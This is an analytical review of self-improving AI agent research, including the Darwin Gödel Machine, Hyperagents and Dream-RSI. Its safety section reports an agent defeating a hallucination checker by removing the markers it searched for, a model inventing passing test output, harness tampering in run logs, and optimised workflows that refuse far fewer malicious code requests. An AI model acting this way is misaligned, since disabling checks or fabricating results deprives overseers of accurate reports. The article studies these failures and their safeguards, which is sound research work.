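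Edits to the search procedure are expensive because they take so long to judge. Sixty SWE-bench tasks give a rough score for a new file editor, but judging a new rule for picking parents requires a whole run, to see what agents it produces. At the DGM's price per run, trying ten rules once each would have cost about $220,000, and one run per rule is not enough to rank them.

Selection would also have trouble rewarding agents for improving rules that all lineages share. If each agent carried its own diagnosis prompt, its children would inherit any improvement, and selection could spread it. But all lineages use the same rule for picking parents, so an agent that improved this rule would help other lineages as much as its own, and its own test score wouldn't rise. The same is true of the archive rules, which an agent might change to keep only the most interesting agents.

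### Two earlier programs that edited their own improver

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of some other program and returns the best one. The improver is itself a program, so it can also work on its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u},\, I_{t-1},\, L)$$

Here $I_t$ is the improver after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the language model, and $\hat{u}$ is the meta-utility, which measures how well an improver improves solutions to ordinary tasks. STOP therefore directly tests the skill of improving programs, whereas the DGM infers it from coding scores. STOP could change anything in the improver, but not the model or the meta-utility.

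With GPT-4, the improvers adopted known search methods such as beam search and genetic algorithms. Their average results rose over several rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5.

In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a single program that solves tasks and rewrites its own code while running, including the code that determines the next rewrite. Working from a high-level goal, it beat several hand-designed agents on maths and reasoning tests. The team presents these experiments as showing that the idea is feasible. They also warn that such a program could become too complicated to understand itself and so lose the ability to improve, but they didn't study when this would happen.

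Both designs move towards Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which can even delete its own proof searcher. However, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that revising the improver doesn't enlarge the set of problems computable with given resources. Any gain has to come from finding good programs sooner or with fewer resources.

### Why the DGM's assumption fails outside coding

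In the DGM, the same agent fixes bugs in Django and edits its own scaffold, so a higher score may mean better edits. If the task were instead to predict whether a conference accepted a research paper, a higher score wouldn't mean the agent was better at writing Python, so selecting agents by score wouldn't favour those that edit the scaffold well. The DGM's diagnosis prompt for o1 would also stop making sense, because it refers to a GitHub issue, a patch and hidden tests.

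In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite the code that edits them. A hyperagent is one program made up of a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. A child inherits both parts, so a better way of making edits can spread through the archive. The team calls the full system DGM-H.

Both parts start out simple. The task agent makes one call to a model and returns the reply. The meta agent has a Bash tool, a file editor and a one-sentence prompt instructing it to modify any part of the codebase. The system also gives the meta agent the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left, but neither appears in the starting prompt.

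The tests, task data, models, number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents stay fixed. That rule is the same as the DGM's, except that its sigmoid is centred on the average score of the three best agents instead of on 0.5, so it keeps separating strong agents from weak ones as scores rise.

### Results in coding and beyond

On Polyglot, five DGM-H runs had a median score of 34.0% on the 50 exercises used in the search, compared with a mean of 40.7% for the DGM's three runs. On exercises not used in the search, DGM-H scored 26.7%, close to the 28.6% estimated earlier for the DGM's best agent. The team calls the two systems comparable, which seems fair. DGM-H reached these scores without a diagnosis step designed for coding.

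The other main experiments are the combined runs on paper review and robot rewards, which also tested the archive. These are the median test scores:

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with a diagnosis step rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| DGM-H with the first meta agent making every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
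| DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored 0.0 on paper review only because of its answer format, so a better baseline is a later agent that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. DGM-H scored 0.710, about 20 percentage points higher.

DGM-H significantly beat the version that kept its first meta agent, so letting the meta agent change helped. But that version was easy to beat, because its meta agent's prompt had no instruction to look at the test results, which a person could have added in one sentence.

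The customised DGM, which has a rewritten diagnosis step, is a better baseline because its prompt includes the agent's log and results. DGM-H had the higher median on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. DGM-H did have a qualitative advantage in the robot test, which asked for a reward function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. Rewarding height directly teaches the robot to stand tall and stay there. DGM-H's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised DGM's agents often wrote rewards that only made it stand.

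The meta agents also built tools for themselves, including a log of scores, a check for one-sided answers and a memory file. In one note in that file, a meta agent compared an agent that was 63% accurate but too harsh with a better-balanced one at 61%, and proposed combining them. If those scores came from 100 papers each, the two-point difference is too small to show which agent was more accurate. A more useful note recorded that a later agent had accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had dropped to 52%.

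### Do learned ways of improving carry over?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. From each of five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most on it, giving less weight to distant descendants. They then froze its meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new task agents. To separate the two parts, they also transferred each one alone:

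| Part transferred | Gain in each of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that something useful carried over in the meta agent, because the starting task agent was the same with or without the transfer.

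The transferred skill may be fairly basic, though. The first task agent again scored 0.0 because of its answer format, so a meta agent that reads the results and fixes the format gets a large part of the gain. After 200 iterations, a full DGM-H search from scratch reached 0.610 and one that started from transferred hyperagents reached 0.640, but the difference is not significant. The transferred skill seems to save time more than it raises the final score.

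Improving a grader that people had already designed is a harder test. With a transferred meta agent, DGM-H raised such a grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new version gave middle grades more often. The full benchmark presumably includes the problems that guided the search, so the true gain may be smaller.

### When agents pick the parents

In a further experiment, the team let agents rewrite the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. All five runs came up with versions of a standard method called the upper confidence bound:

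$$\text{score}(i) = \tilde{\alpha}_i + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n_i+1}}$$

Here $\tilde{\alpha}_i$ is agent $i$'s rescaled test score, $n_i$ is its number of children, $N$ is the total number of children, and $w$ sets how much the search explores. With 20 children in total, an agent with no children gets a bonus of $1.74w$, and an agent with four gets $0.78w$. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and recency, and some explored more when progress stalled.

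The editable rule averaged 0.491, between the earlier results for random choice (0.428) and the hand-written rule (0.532), but neither difference was significant. The team suspects that the learned rules became too complicated and sensitive. The credit problem may also have contributed, because the newest agent's version of the rule picked the next parents regardless of that agent's own score.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-part design to write programs that learn to solve optimisation problems. One agent edits both itself and the agent that writes the programs, but the rule for picking parents is again hand-written and borrowed from the DGM.

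### Testing a search rule on old searches

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, avoid running a whole new search for every rule they want to test. Their system searches for better programs, such as faster code for graphics processors. A coding agent that never changes writes each attempt. A separate piece of code, the exploration policy, decides which attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop. The system improves only this policy:

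1. The current policy directs a real search, and the system stores every attempt and its score in a tree.
2. The system replays all stored searches under the policy. When the policy continues an attempt, the replay returns the attempt that really came next, with its recorded score, so nothing has to run again.
3. A model studies the replays and rewrites the policy's code, and the system replays the searches under the new version. It does this three times.
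4. The version with the best average replay score directs the next real search. This may be the old version.

The replay score rewards policies that reach the best recorded result in few attempts and run attempts in parallel. It can't reward beating the original search's best result or following a branch past the point where that search stopped. This may make policies too cautious. On one graphics task, the system reached a final performance of 1.59 when it replayed only the latest search and 1.90 when it replayed all searches, but it also made more attempts in the second case (786 versus 430).

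The DGM's archive would be harder to replay, because a different parent rule would soon pick agents that the original run never modified.

Zheng and colleagues compared their system with one that kept the same hand-designed starting policy throughout. On two graphics tasks, the fixed policy needed 2.43 and 1.79 times as many attempts as the changing policy to reach the same result. On two others, the changing policy produced code that ran 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast as the fixed policy's code, for a similar number of attempts. On three maths problems, the changing policy did slightly better on one, slightly worse on another and equally well on the third.

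For the Lasso, a standard statistical method, the system searched for faster solvers and tested them on six new datasets:

| Model writing the attempts | Policy | Attempts | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fixed | 550 | 3,587 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Changing | 317 | 2,931 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Fixed | 3,200 | 2,517 ms |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Changing | 1,879 | 2,351 ms |

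The result with Pro depends on a single large dataset, and the changing policy's solver was slower on the other five. It was about 13% slower than the fixed policy's solver by the geometric mean, which the search used to score solvers. With Flash, the changing policy's solver was about 8% faster by the same measure.

The experiment closest to the DGM improved a scaffold for Claude Opus 4.8. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 72.5% to 80.9%, while another automatic method, Meta-Harness, reached 79%. The team did not run a fixed-policy comparison because it estimated that a second search would cost over $100,000.

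These attempt counts leave out the work of rewriting the policy, but that work was probably small, since a Lasso search needed at most 12 rewrites. People still shaped the learned policies a great deal, because the rewriting prompt specifies how to rank branches and which errors to treat as repairable.

### Is an editable search procedure better at equal cost?

None of these systems has clearly shown that a rewritten search procedure is better than a fixed one. Dream-RSI comes closest, since it often matched or beat a fixed policy with similar or fewer attempts. But it was compared only with its own starting policy, not with a rule like the DGM's or HGM's, and the reported results have no error bars. In *Hyperagents*, the hand-written rule for selecting parents had the highest median, and the runs were matched by iterations instead of cost.

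A proper test of two parent rules is now affordable. If runs vary as much as they did in Rong He's simulation of the DGM, detecting a 5-point difference between the rules would take about 45 runs of each. These runs would have cost about $2 million at the DGM's original price, but would cost about $4,000 at the $45 per run that Ren and colleagues paid.

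## Did agents game their score, and what safeguards were used?

In a side experiment, separate from the runs behind the main SWE-bench and Polyglot results, a DGM agent got a perfect score by removing the text that the scoring program searched for. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, meaning that the agent raises its measured score without solving the problem the score stands for.

### Invented tool results

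The experiment tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool. In one published example, it made up output showing that six Django tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though no test had run. It then wrote that such a short time was expected and that the bug was fixed.

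The model's output becomes part of its later input, so the agent then treated the invented results as real. Sakana AI describes this as the DGM hacking its reward function, which seems wrong for the ordinary benchmark runs. Hidden tests determine the score in those runs, so an invented log doesn't raise it and probably lowers it, because the agent has no reason to keep working on a patch it treats as having passed.

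Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 150 iterations with a new score that measured how well agents avoided this fault. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could get up to two points per task:

- up to one point for a log with no invented tool use
- up to one more, available only if the log was clean, for using a tool in every call to the model

The agent's score was its average over the three tasks. The team thought three were enough because an agent that invents results on one task will probably do so on others. Three is still a small sample, since an agent with an independent one-in-three chance of inventing results on each task would not invent any on these three about 30% of the time.

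To detect when the model imitated a tool call instead of making one, the scaffold wrote special markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool. The scoring program then looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate an imitation. The team hid the scoring program from the agents. But the code that wrote the markers was in `coding_agent.py`, which agents can edit, and the team protected the markers only by instructing agents to leave them alone.

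### Agents 96 and 114

Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, which made invented calls easier to detect. Later edits tried to handle these calls, for example by deleting a tool result from the model's text when the scaffold had not run that tool.

Zhang and colleagues classify deleting invented results as a partial solution without objective hacking. Deleting an invented result stops the model from relying on it later, but may also remove the evidence that the scoring program uses to detect it. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model invented fewer results.

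Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. Its last patch replaced the markers with a structured record of each tool's name, input and result. The scoring program searched for markers that the scaffold no longer wrote, so it reported no imitation whether or not the model was still inventing results.

A comment in the patch describes the change as using a "structured format instead of text markers", which reads like routine tidying. The edit broke an explicit instruction, but the code doesn't show whether the model was trying to defeat the check. The search would reward the edit either way, because it receives only the score.

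Zhang and colleagues report that objective hacking was more frequent when agents could see the checking code, but they give no rates. Hiding that code evidently wasn't enough while part of the measurement code was in the agent's own repository. The main runs are much better protected against this because a separate program grades the patches, so an agent can't turn a failed task into a solved one by changing its log. However, o1's diagnosis prompt does include hidden test results.

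### What an archive does with a bad edit

A child starts with its parent's code, so a bad edit reaches every descendant unless a later patch removes it. The DGM's selection formula can make this worse, because an edit that falsely raises an agent's score also makes that agent much more likely to become a parent.

The archive also makes a bad edit easier to trace and undo. Researchers can find the patch that introduced it, list the agents that inherited it, and restart from the last ancestor without it. Sakana AI credits this record with exposing the marker trick quickly. But someone still has to inspect the record, and a flaw that added two points to a SWE-bench score would probably not prompt them to do so the way a perfect score after two edits would.

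Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for such flaws in published run logs. They had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, read the edits from each iteration and flag "harness tampering". The term covers edits that distort how an agent runs, tests or records its work, and breaches such as exceeding its permissions. The model flagged 63.1% of the DGM's iterations and 73.6% of those from *Hyperagents*. The final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 flagged edits in the DGM and 5.2 in *Hyperagents*, some of them from the first ten iterations.

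These rates are hard to interpret because the auditor makes mistakes. Among edits the researchers planted, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. Real patches contain many edits, and at that rate the auditor would flag a patch of ten harmless edits 48% of the time. Ordinary edits may cause fewer false alarms, since the harmless planted ones were designed to resemble tampering.

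The definition also applies regardless of intent or whether the edit helped the agent. In the DGM, 30% of the flags concerned record-keeping, such as logs and state tracking. The faulty test counter in the best Polyglot agent's lineage is careless code that could fit the definition. A bug like that can mislead the agent about its own work, but it can't change the official grade. The audit is therefore better evidence that faulty code persists in lineages than that the DGM's benchmark scores are false.

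An archive can also preserve an agent that was safe when the system tested it but has since become unsafe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the DGM's, studied this using the DGM's functions for sampling parents and updating the archive. Editor models, which stayed unchanged, rewrote permission-checking programs to try to make them use fewer resources.

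One such program saved the result of a permission check and repeated the check only when the user's access token changed version. The program passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone could withdraw a permission without changing the token's version. The new program kept acting on the old permission, while the original program, which checked every time, remained correct.

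In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program through iteration 100 because it still relied on the old test scores, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When the researchers retested the stored programs and updated their scores, the system selected a correct program in all 48 runs. Tests with new combinations of events still exposed unsafe behaviour in three runs.

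A search could still keep unsafe agents in its archive as stepping stones, provided that it retests each program before running it. In a related experiment, the system ran an unsafe program in 132 of 432 selections after the rule change. Retesting only the parents left that number unchanged, but retesting the program about to run reduced it to zero, even though some parents were still unsafe.

Old versions can help with repairs too. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues took 42 failed programs and had models edit either the failed version or the original correct one. After six generations, 14 programs were still unsafe when models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. Most of that gap came from one model, Qwen3 Coder, and stronger editors left fewer failures.

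### The safeguards and their gaps

The DGM, HGM and MGM teams relied mainly on containment:

| Safeguard | Reported for | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated containers | DGM, HGM, MGM | Damage to the host computer | Flaws in an agent that someone later uses elsewhere |
| Time limits | DGM, HGM | Endless loops and runaway use of resources | Harmful actions that take little time |
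| Restricted network | DGM, MGM | Contact with outside systems | Insecure code in the agent's patches |
| Recorded lineage | DGM, HGM, MGM | Loss of earlier versions and of the origin of a change | Flaws that nobody looks for |
| Human review | DGM, HGM | Obvious misbehaviour | Edits that look harmless |

The safeguards varied in strictness. MGM's containers had no network access and could read the host's files but not change them. The DGM's agents had limited network access, and a complete block was probably not possible because they call commercial models over the internet. HGM limited each agent run to one hour in the main comparison and five hours in the longer search.

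Zhang and colleagues also monitored scores and code changes and did not use the resulting agents in real development work. Their published code includes a warning that model-written programs may behave destructively even without malicious intent.

Human reviewers can miss flaws in an agent's code. The HGM team read its agents' patches and singled out one as interesting, although the repair function it added did not fix anything. Review also gets harder as agents accumulate code, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's logic too complex for people to oversee.

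None of these safeguards measures qualities that the benchmark leaves out. An agent that fixed more Django bugs but wrote less secure code would still score higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could amplify such problems over generations. Liu and colleagues say they ran no dedicated safety or bias audits of MGM's evolved agents, and they call for a new safety review before anyone gives such agents access to production systems.

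Zhang and colleagues are confident that their work was "never unsafe", but say that scaled-up versions could be. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, and base their confidence on sandboxing and the limits of the models available at the time. The argument about model limits is already weaker, because the best models now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold. A new experiment would have to rely much more on containment and testing.

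### Safety losses in related systems

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured some qualities that coding benchmarks leave out. In one experiment, agents built on eight models could write a tool for a harmless task and reuse it on a similar task with a hidden danger. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks a bundle of files, then receive a bundle whose file names point outside the intended folder.

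On average, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases. The tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases, and in another 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks. Self-made tools are therefore often unsafe, but reusing them may not have made the agents worse, since a model writing new code for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

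A before-and-after test gives clearer evidence that optimizing an agent can make it less safe. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows written as code, to improve an agent on short programming problems without changing the model's weights. After 20 iterations, the agent's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

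The new workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts at each task and had a model choose one, much like the procedure that the DGM's best SWE-bench agent developed. The model tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a simulation.

Extra attempts alone could explain much of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request probably tend to have the same outcome, which would make three refusals more common than that, so other parts of the workflow may have contributed. Adding a safety instruction to the step that chooses among the attempts raised refusals only to 13.1%. SWE-bench and Polyglot wouldn't reveal a similar drop in a DGM agent, because they test whether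 it can write working code, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

Self-modification doesn't always make behaviour worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports on agents that rewrote their own scaffolds and were selected by a numerical grade. The researchers then tested them on a different task, writing kernels (small routines that need to run fast), and counted how often they gamed the measure of success. The first agent did so in 55% of 38 cases, a later one in 39%, and an even later one in 32%. A human-designed agent did so in 39%.

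The fall from 55% to 32% is about two standard errors, so it is reasonably good evidence of a real improvement in this lineage. The selection grade did not measure gaming on these tasks, and the researchers don't know which edits reduced it. A search with the same kind of grade could presumably also produce agents that game more.

### Using the search to improve safety

Zhang and colleagues hope that a DGM could improve safety directly if its score included properties such as honesty or transparency. They suggest building in written principles for the agent to follow, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, and perhaps adding a component that agents can't modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

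The Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment was a first attempt at this, and its top-scoring agent had disabled the check for hallucinations. One repair would be to record tool calls outside the agent's code and compare that record with what the model wrote, so that the evidence would remain intact even if the agent rewrote its own log.

Iacob and colleagues argue that the fixed evaluation criteria in the DGM, HGM and *Hyperagents* leave them open to reward hacking. Their system can replace its graders during a run, but it adopts a new grader only after checking it against correct answers that don't depend on any grader. Such answers are easier to find for a bug fix than for a property like honesty.
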